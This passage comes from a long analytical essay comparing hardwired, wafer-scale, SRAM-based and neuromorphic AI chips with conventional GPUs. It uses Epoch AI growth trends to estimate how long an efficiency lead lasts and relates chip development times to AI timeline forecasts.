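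Long conversations are a harder problem. If each weight takes one transistor, HC1 has 45 billion left for everything else. SRAM normally needs six transistors per bit, so even if all 45 billion were used for SRAM, they would hold less than a gigabyte, enough for a 16-bit key-value cache of about 7,000 tokens. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 17.2 gigabytes, so HC1 would have to fetch most of the cache from outside the chip, and memory bandwidth would limit it again.

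### What it costs to fix a model

At HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would need

$$\frac{10^{12}}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 125$$

chips, using about 25 kilowatts. Four Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights at 8 bits each and would use about 7 kilowatts, though they would generate text much more slowly for each user. Taalas's planned second chip, HC2, is supposed to hold 20 billion weights, which would reduce the number of chips to 50.

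The Kaitchup reports that Taalas simulated DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, running on such a set of chips at about 12,000 tokens a second for each user. The model has 61 layers, so each layer would have about 1.4 microseconds, including the time to pass results between chips. HC1 takes about 1.8 microseconds per layer on a much smaller model that needs no links between chips. The estimate therefore depends on faster circuits and very fast links, and Taalas would have to build the system to confirm it.

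Changing the model means making new chips. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil. Taalas designed HC1 so that a new model changes only two of more than 100 layers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it can turn new weights into working cards in two months. However, each chip in a 125-chip set would hold different weights and need its own two custom layers, or 250 in all.

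Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. A buyer would more naturally compare that expense with the price of GPUs, which could also run next year's model, than with the much larger cost of training.

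The cost per token depends far more on how long a chip stays useful than on its electricity use. The Kaitchup puts the cost of running HC1 at $0.0075 per million tokens. A card producing 17,000 tokens a second continuously would generate about 540 billion tokens in a year, at a total cost of about $4,000. Electricity would account for about $175 of that at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all the rest would go to hardware, so a card that becomes obsolete after one year instead of four would cost much more per token.

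Llama 3.1 was 19 months old when Taalas announced HC1. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, inferred that the lead time for new models must be long. Bajic's explanation for the chip's unusual number format, that work began before low-precision formats were standardised, is consistent with that. The two-month figure covers putting a new model on an existing design, not developing the design itself.

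Taalas's main technical answer is a low-rank adapter, a small correction added to a fixed layer. If *W* is the layer's weight matrix and *x* its input, the output becomes

$$y = Wx + B(Ax)$$

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices that the chip keeps in SRAM. A 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 16.8 million fixed weights, while an adapter that squeezes the input down to 16 numbers and expands it again has only 131,072 adjustable ones. Adapters can teach a model a specialised task or a different style. They can't turn it into a larger model or one with a different structure.

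XPU.pub's analysis of the design, *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency*, suggests that two other parts are adjustable. The ROM may store each weight as a position in a table of permitted values, so that loading a new table changes all the weights that refer to it. Switches between blocks may let the operator rearrange the network's structure slightly. One chip could then run several minor releases of the same model. XPU.pub still concludes that the gains do not justify the risk of obsolescence for general use, and that the design better suits embedded devices that rarely need updates. That seems right for frontier models at their present rate of change, but a widely used small model might stay in service long enough to pay for its chips.

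### Whole wafers

Cerebras, a Californian company, keeps weights close to its processors without fixing them. Its chip is a square of 46,225 square millimetres cut from a single wafer, 57 times the area of HC1. The obstacle to making a chip this large is manufacturing defects. If they occur at random with an average density *D*, the chance that a chip of area *A* has none is

$$P = e^{-DA}$$

With one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, 44% of HC1-sized chips would have no defects. A Cerebras wafer would have 46 defects on average, and only about 1 wafer in 10²⁰ would have none.

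Cerebras therefore designs the wafer to tolerate defects. By the company's account, its third-generation wafer has about 970,000 cores and needs only 900,000 of them. Each core has its own memory and a router connected to its neighbours. After testing a wafer, Cerebras sets the routers to send data around the faulty cores, so that software can use the working cores as an unbroken grid. Since a core measures about 0.05 square millimetres, 46 isolated defects would disable less than 3 square millimetres of silicon.

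Mead expected analog learning circuits to fill whole wafers, because a network that learns can adapt to its own faults. The first BrainScaleS machine did use analog wafers, but the commercial product is digital and relies on spare cores. Spare cores let every wafer run the same program and trained weights, whereas a network that has learned to avoid one wafer's faults would not suit another. Mead was right that large parallel systems could tolerate defects well enough to use a whole wafer, but they did not need learning to do so.

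Cerebras rates the wafer's 44 gigabytes of SRAM at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times an H100's memory bandwidth. At that rate, reading the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits would take less than a microsecond, so memory alone would allow over a million tokens a second. The measured speed is 1,936 tokens a second, about 0.15% of that. Most of the time must go to something other than reading weights, probably moving results between cores and waiting for each layer to finish before starting the next. Once the weights are in on-chip memory, making that memory faster does little to speed up output for a single user.

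Energy per token again depends on how many users share the machine. heise online gives the wafer's power as 15 kilowatts. With one user, that would be 7.7 joules per token, over twice as much as the H200. After loading the 16-bit weights, the wafer has room for the caches of about 100 conversations of 2,000 tokens. If it could serve them all at full speed, it would use about 75 millijoules per token, slightly more than the full H100, but each user would get text about 46 times faster.

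A wafer can switch to a new model by loading different weights, and it can also train models, as AI Central points out in comparing the two designs. But it stores weights less densely. A trillion weights at 8 bits would fill 23 wafers, while the 125 HC1 chips needed to hold a trillion weights have only about as much silicon as two wafers. Customers have accepted the lower density for speed. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing in stages through 2028, enough to power at most 50,000 wafers at 15 kilowatts each.

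### Groq and the GPU makers

Groq also stored its weights in SRAM, but on chips of ordinary size. An ordinary processor selects its next instruction as it runs, and waits when data arrive late. A neural network performs nearly the same sequence of calculations for every token, so Groq's compiler can work out the whole schedule in advance, including when each number will reach each circuit. The chip therefore needs little hardware for managing delays, and its response time is predictable. HyperAccel, a competitor with similar plans, notes in *Know Your Enemy, Know Yourself, Part 3* that Groq gave up training entirely to specialise in running language models.

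Very little in commercial neural-network chips imitates a brain. Groq's chip has local memory and parallel arithmetic, but a central schedule controls all of it, which is nearly the opposite of neurons firing whenever they have a signal to send.

The weakness is again memory capacity. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so even Llama 3.1 8B would need 35 chips at 8 bits per weight. Semi Doped's podcast *Nvidia "Acquires" Groq* (2026) lists large models among the design's difficulties and suggests uses where a quick response matters most, such as live translation and robotics. 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's current system uses at least 2,000 Groq chips and dozens of GPUs to run a trillion-weight model. The article contrasts this with 50 of Taalas's planned HC2 chips, but the Groq chips already exist and can load a different model.

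In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Some accounts incorrectly say it bought the company. NVIDIA also took on much of Groq's design team, according to heise online. In March 2026, NVIDIA presented the Groq 3 language processing unit, a chip dedicated to inference.

NVIDIA uses Groq chips alongside its GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt, which they can do in parallel, and the Groq chips, which have faster memory, generate the answer. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that AMD has made a similar arrangement with Cerebras.

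Splitting the work adds a delay because the GPU must send the key-value cache to the other chip. For Llama 3 8B and a 4,000-token prompt, the cache is 537 megabytes. Sending it over a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second would take about 8 milliseconds, long enough for HC1 to generate over 140 tokens. Sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready would avoid much of this delay.

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it would buy Taalas and develop systems combining Taalas's technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that the purchase closed on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional. Taalas had spent only $30 million on its first product, with a team of 24.

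AMD's acquisition of Taalas is strong evidence that AMD wants faster inference, but much weaker evidence that customers want models fixed in silicon. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) reported three days after the deal closed that AMD's plans for combining the products were still unknown. XPU.pub raises the possibility that AMD will drop the chips and give the engineers other work. In a loose precedent, AMD hired the team behind Untether AI, another Toronto inference-chip company, in 2025 (Scott, 2026, *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*). Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that AMD was also paying for the two-month design process, which could be useful even for chips that keep their weights in ordinary memory.

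If AMD does sell fixed-model chips, it may let customers test a model before committing to it. 凤凰网 describes a reported plan in which a customer first runs a model on Instinct GPUs and moves it to Taalas hardware once it has been shown to work well. That would reduce the risk of manufacturing chips for a poor model, but some of the model's useful life would pass before the chips arrive.

### The market for spiking chips

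Companies that sell spiking chips mostly target devices that run on very little power. A coin cell holding 0.7 watt-hours has enough energy to run a 1-milliwatt chip for about a month, or an HC1 card for 13 seconds. A sensor that listens for one word or monitors an empty room usually has nothing to detect, so a chip that works only when something changes can save a lot of energy. Language models keep their hardware busy, so this approach saves much less energy for them.

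*The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* (Muir and Sheik, 2025) attributes the slow sales of neuromorphic chips to the difficulty of programming them for general tasks and deploying them in large numbers. Early users often had to design a network by hand for each application. Surrogate gradients now let engineers train spiking networks with tools much like those they already use.

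Deployment was hard for analog chips because each one needs its own calibration. If that took a minute, a million chips would take nearly two years on a single test machine. Muir and Sheik report that newer devices are replacing analog circuits with digital ones, which don't need calibration. They think both problems now have workable answers and expect the chips to sell for use in wearables, household devices and other battery-powered products. Both work for SynSense, which sells such chips, so their optimism about sales is best read with some caution. Their account of the obstacles is more persuasive because a seller has little reason to exaggerate them.

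Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) are more ambitious in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*. They argue that the field has reached a critical point and describe what much larger systems would need, including sparse connections and activity, circuits that users can reconfigure, and shared software. They expect different designs for different uses. Steve Furber and Christian Mayr, who led the development of SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2, co-wrote the review, so it draws on experience with working machines. But it is a plan for building a market at large scale, while the sales that Muir and Sheik foresee would come from small chips. Selling millions of them for earphones and cameras would pay for better tools and training methods, but would give manufacturers little reason to solve the memory and wiring problems of a trillion-weight machine.

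## Growth of conventional computing and the lead a rival needs

A chip meant to replace the GPU has to compete with the GPUs on sale when it arrives, and those will be better and far more numerous than today's. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, mostly because companies build more hardware and partly because the hardware improves. If GPUs keep improving at the present rate, a rival with a tenfold lead in energy efficiency would lose it in about seven years unless it improved too.

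### What the growth figures measure

The growth rates below come from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, which publishes the fullest set of trend figures. Several are from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the rest are from its other pages.

| Quantity | Growth per year | What Epoch AI counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.36 times | Rated 16-bit operations per second |
| Energy efficiency | 1.4 times | Rated speed divided by rated power, for leading chips |
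| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Rated speed divided by estimated price, since 2023 |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Rated 8-bit speed of new chips, since 2024 |
| Total computing capacity | 3.3 times | Rated 8-bit speed of all chips, since 2022 |
| Largest data centre, by computing | 3.3 times | Rated 8-bit speed of the record holder, since August 2024 |
| Largest data centre, by power | 2.3 times | Power capacity of its computing equipment, since mid-2024 |
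| Frontier training compute | 5 times | Total operations used to train the largest language models, since 2020 |

The 36% trend in chip speed leaves out some of the gain from matrix units. NVIDIA's best 16-bit rate rose from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 in 2016 to 990 trillion on the H100 in 2022, a 52-fold gain in about six years. These figures come from Epoch AI, which takes the ratings of more than 180 AI chips from their data sheets.

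Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware was doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% a year in 2026. NVIDIA's ratings for the H100 and Rubin, which are four years apart, imply efficiency gains of 36% a year for 8-bit arithmetic but only 12% for 16-bit.

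Performance per dollar is harder to estimate because most AI chips have no list price. Epoch AI uses reported transaction prices for NVIDIA's chips and procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's, then weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation counts for half as much as an 8-bit one. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The data exclude Groq and Cerebras, so the trend describes almost only conventional chips.

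Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting each one into H100-equivalents. It divides the chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. It uses company accounts, analysts and press reports to estimate sales, and most of its uncertainty ranges span about a factor of two.

The two growth rates for capacity differ because Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 covers the total stock since 2022, while the figure of 2.5 covers new chips since 2024. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, which raised the first figure. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin to count.

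To assess individual data centres, Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements. It sometimes infers a site's power from the size of the cooling equipment. When it knows which chips a site uses, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

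Training compute, unlike the other measures, is a total number of operations. The trend follows models that were among the five largest when they were released, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for its growth. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Most of these measures assume that chips run at their rated speed, so they are a poor guide to memory-bound work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer index that also covers memory and communication between chips. Over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times on this index, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Conventional hardware therefore became about 1.8 times better at running agents per unit of computing capacity. GPU makers are also improving memory traffic, where neural-network hardware was supposed to have its advantage.

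### How much comes from building more

Computing capacity is power multiplied by efficiency. If capacity grows 3.3 times a year and efficiency 1.4 times, then power must grow by

$$\frac{3.3}{1.4} \approx 2.4$$

times a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for about 72% of the growth and better efficiency for 28%. With the newer growth rate of 2.5, power would grow 1.8 times a year and still account for more than 60%.

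The figures for single sites give a similar result. The record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months and the record power every ten, which implies that efficiency has improved by about 43% a year. This is only a partial check, because Epoch AI works out some sites' power from their chips.

Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and losses. Actual use is lower, since data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity.

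Training costs also show that most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and cost by a factor of about 3.5, so each dollar buys roughly 43% more computing each year.

### The largest data centre in brain-equivalents

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s and 1,246 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment. At the H100's 8-bit peak, that is

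$$1.475 \times 10^{6} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{21}$$

operations a second. Dividing by estimates of the brain's computing power gives the number of brains it could match on arithmetic alone.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Brain-equivalents in Colossus 2 | Power for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹³ | 290 million | 4 W |
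| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 29 million | 43 W |
| Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 2.9 million | 430 W |
| Bostrom, and the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 29,000 | 43 kW |
| Less than 10% likely to be too low, according to Carlsmith | 10²¹ | 3 | 430 MW |

Even if matching a brain takes 10²¹ operations per second, which is a very high estimate, one existing site can do enough arithmetic for about three brains at its peak rate. Real programs might reach 40% of that rate, which would be enough for about one brain. It is therefore very hard to defend the claim that superintelligence needs a new kind of hardware because conventional chips cannot supply the operations.

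Memory sets a much tighter limit. If each H100-equivalent comes with 80 gigabytes, as an H100 does, the site has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ bytes. At one byte per synapse and 10¹⁴ synapses per brain, that is enough for about 1,200 different brains, compared with the 2.9 million that its processors could run on Carlsmith's central estimate. Copies of a single mind could share one set of weights, as users of a language model do, but minds that had each learned different things could not, so for them denser memory would help more than faster processors.

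Running one mind very fast is also harder than running many at ordinary speed. A mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10¹⁹ to think 10,000 times faster. About 5,000 H100s could perform that many operations, but each step of thought would have to wait for data to pass between the chips. The case for hardware with local memory and short links is stronger for speeding up a single mind than for supplying the total computing power.

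The computing needed for training doesn't change the conclusion much. Running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, so Grok 4's training used about 500 times as many operations. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less computing than companies already have, but nobody knows how to build one.

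### How long an efficiency lead lasts

Suppose a new chip uses one-tenth as much energy per operation as the best GPU, and then never improves. With GPUs gaining 40% a year, a lead of *L* times lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln L}{\ln 1.4}$$

years, or about 7 years when *L* is 10. The same formula works for other trends.

| Initial lead | Energy, at 40% a year | Price, at 49% a year | 16-bit energy, at 12% a year |
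|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| 100 times | 14 years | 12 years | 41 years |
| 1,000 times | 21 years | 17 years | 61 years |

A new chip's lead starts to shrink when its engineers choose the GPU they want to beat. If the chip takes three years to reach the market, GPUs will be 2.7 times more efficient by then, and a tenfold lead will have shrunk to about 3.6-fold. The lead of Taalas's HC1 has already shrunk this way, with about a fivefold advantage over a fully loaded H100 but only a twofold advantage over a fully loaded Rubin.

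The calculation is too pessimistic if the rival keeps improving, and a rival that also gained 40% a year would keep its lead indefinitely. A rival made in the same factories as GPUs might well match that rate, because each new manufacturing process would help both. A chip made from new materials would need its own improvements, which could come faster at first because the technology is young.

It also fails if GPUs stop improving. Frank and Edwards expect only about an eightfold gain from ordinary digital logic, which GPUs improving at 40% a year would use up in about six years. A rival that started with a hundredfold lead would then still be more than ten times ahead. Under Ho and colleagues' more generous limits, the trend could continue for 12 to 21 years, long enough to overtake most measured leads.

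A lead might also not last as long, because arithmetic may be the wrong thing to measure. If efficiency at running agents improved 1.8 times faster than arithmetic efficiency, it grew about 2.5-fold in a year, and at that pace a tenfold lead would last only two and a half years. But this estimate relies on a single year, when buyers were switching to a new generation of GPUs, and the index did not measure energy.

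### How much a new chip adds to the total

A very efficient chip makes little difference until companies install a lot of it. If it performs *E* times as many operations per joule as existing hardware and runs on a share *s* of the power, total computing changes by a factor of

$$(1 - s) + sE$$

With *E* at 100 and *s* at 0.1%, the factor is 1.099, an increase of about 10%. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, conventional capacity increases by that much in less than six weeks.

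Even a 0.1% share of the 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 is 30 megawatts, about as much as 15,000 Darwin Monkeys would use. Doubling the world's computing would take about 1% of the 30 gigawatts with a chip 100 times as efficient, and 11% with one ten times as efficient.

The sum counts every operation as equally useful. If the new chip could run only small models or one fixed model, its extra 10% might be worth much less to an AI company than 10% more GPUs. It could be worth more for some tasks, for example generating text for a single user, where GPUs run far below their rated speed.

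It also assumes that the hundredfold advantage applies to the whole machine. Epoch AI reports that GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. If a new chip cut that part to a hundredth and nothing else changed, the site would use 60.4% as much power, a gain of only 1.7 times. The real gain would be larger because cooler chips need less cooling, but a hundredfold gain would also require more efficient host computers and networks.

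The new chip would be far more valuable if the supply of power were fixed. Conventional capacity would then grow only through gains in efficiency, by a factor of 1.4 a year, and a 10% addition would equal more than three months of growth.

### A thousandfold jump in training

Suppose someone built a chip that could train models and gave an AI company 1,000 times as much training computing as it has now. If training compute kept growing 5 times a year, the company would have reached that level anyway in

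$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln 5} \approx 4.3$$

years. Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year gives a range of 3.9 to 5 years. An invention of this size would therefore bring forward the computing expected in about 2031. It would not open up a level that conventional chips could never reach.

The present growth rate may not last, however, and if growth slows, the thousandfold jump would equal more years of growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, growth would be about 2.9 times a year, and the jump would equal 6.4 years of growth.

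The leading AI companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's computing. Epoch AI points out that they could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their computing could grow only about as fast as total production. If it grew 2.5 times a year, the same jump would equal 7.5 years of growth. If spending stopped growing and only performance per dollar improved, the jump would equal 17 years of growth.

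The "usable" condition is the hardest to meet, because the chips with the largest measured advantages are poorly suited to backpropagation. A thousandfold gain in inference alone would speed up reinforcement learning by at most about five times.

### The case for conventional chips

GPUs have a large body of software, and software can matter as much as the chip. SpiNNaker ran 20 times faster on the same processors after its programmers divided the work differently. Thousands of engineers make such improvements for GPUs, so a rival has to match both the chip and their accumulated work.

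Conventional chips also have factories and data centres in place. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking would have a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts by 2028. Companies are designing these buildings around the weight, cooling and networking of conventional racks. A new chip that fits into the same racks could use these buildings, but one that needs very low temperatures or an unusual layout might not be able to.

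Google's TPU is evidence that a different design can grow quickly if it uses the existing supply chain. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But TPUs do the same matrix arithmetic as GPUs and run the same kinds of model, whereas spiking and analog chips would also need new models.

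Buyers often care more about price than energy. The New Carlisle data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic uses about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 840 at Colossus 2. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Trainium2 bought about 2.5 times as much computing as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB200, although the comparison uses Amazon's costs and NVIDIA's selling prices. Saving energy is worth little at present prices, since five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. Even a rival that used no electricity would therefore lose if it cost much more to make.

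Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave a more general explanation of how one kind of chip becomes dominant. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, she argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its competitors. Neural networks lost out to other methods for decades because ordinary processors ran them badly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

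The same process now favours GPUs. Researchers try the ideas that GPUs run well, those ideas improve fastest, and chip makers then design the next GPU for them. Transformers fit this pattern because they can process every token of a training text in parallel. A spiking network that has to run its time steps in order is at a disadvantage, and few researchers have hardware that might suit it better.

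Hooker's argument gives some support to both sides because it explains the GPU's lead without proving that GPUs are the best possible hardware. Spiking and analog networks might perform much better if they received the kind of research effort that transformers have. But that research has not been done, so a company choosing chips this year cannot benefit from it.

### The case for a successor

Conventional computing can't keep growing at its present rate for long. If AI's power use kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, AI would need about 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2030, well over half of the electricity the world now generates. Even at a factor of 1.8 a year, it would need about 550 gigawatts. When growth in power slows, efficiency will account for more of the growth in computing, and a large gain in efficiency could become the easiest way to add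 computing capacity.

Published forecasts are lower than this but still very large. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a forecast by RAND, an American research organisation, that AI data centres will need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects the world's AI data centres to need more than 130 additional gigawatts by 2030, while American power generation grows by only 30. This compares global demand with American supply, so it overstates the shortfall unless nearly all the new data centres are in the United States.

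Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks American power supply will probably keep up, even if the country's AI data centres need 100 gigawatts by 2030. Companies willing to pay for the chips can usually pay for the power, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. If data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, they could free up 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity. A training run might need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and no single American power plant produces more than about 7, but companies could spread the run over several sites.

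Ostrovsky's reasoning is convincing for the next few years, when electricity costs little compared with chips. It is weaker for the 2030s, because building power plants fast enough to sustain these growth rates would eventually strain any country. Local power limits could matter sooner. The owner of a site with a fixed grid connection could install ten times as much computing if the hardware were ten times as efficient, and the extra computing could be worth far more than the savings on electricity.

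Money may limit the growth of conventional computing before electrical power does. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American economic output in early 2026, and the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. If the computing capacity sold each year grew 2.5-fold annually and performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold, spending would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year. It would pass $13 trillion in five years, more than a tenth of the world's present output. A shortage of money would favour a successor to conventional hardware only if the successor were cheap as well as efficient.

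Investors may prefer to expand any new technology in stages. Epoch AI argues that companies might scale up conventional AI in tenfold steps, checking the results each time, and that longer lead times would then slow growth. This argument is stronger for an unproven chip. Going from one 2-kilowatt Darwin Monkey to 30 megawatts would take just over four tenfold steps, or about eight years if each step took two years.

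If AI can write and test compilers and training code cheaply, a new chip would no longer need decades of human programming to catch up with GPU software. AI could also search for circuits whose physics suits a particular network, which has been slow and difficult for human engineers. Using AI this way is probably the best answer to the hardware lottery, because it makes ideas that don't suit GPUs easier to try.

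But conventional chip makers can use the same AI design tools, and they have more data and money. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to simplify a multiplication circuit for a future TPU. AI-assisted design would therefore help an alternative most if GPUs were close to a physical limit and the alternative still had a lot of room to improve.

### Chip development and AI forecasts

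New chips take years to develop. Taalas, founded in 2023, took about three years to announce HC1, using a digital design and an established manufacturing process. IBM produced TrueNorth about six years after its DARPA funding began and introduced NorthPole nine years later. Even an established maker can need several years for a new structure. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic until 2030. Unconventional AI gave itself five years to reach its thousandfold energy goal.

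The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to advance faster than that. In its November 2026 update, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A chip project that began today and moved as fast as Taalas would finish around the end of 2029. If the forecast is right, the first such AI will run on chips that already exist or are close to production, nearly all of them conventional.

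Bostrom once made the case for superhuman AI by 2033. That date would leave time for two projects at Taalas's speed or one at TrueNorth's. A successor could then matter, but it would have to work on the first or second attempt and be ready for mass production almost immediately.

AI researchers as a group used to expect a much longer wait. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 2,778 of them gave on average a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The survey predates three years of rapid progress, so its dates are better treated as a slow scenario than as a current forecast. The 21 years until 2047 are enough time to develop a new kind of hardware, train a generation of engineers and build factories for it. But if physical limits allowed efficiency to keep growing by 40% a year, conventional chips would become more than 1,000 times as efficient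 over the same period.

If the short forecasts are right, events may happen in the opposite order to the one Bostrom and de Garis had in mind. Conventional chips would supply the computing for the first AI systems better than human engineers, and those systems might then design the neural-network hardware. They would still have to wait for factories to make and test it. Taalas says changing two layers of a finished design takes two months, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.
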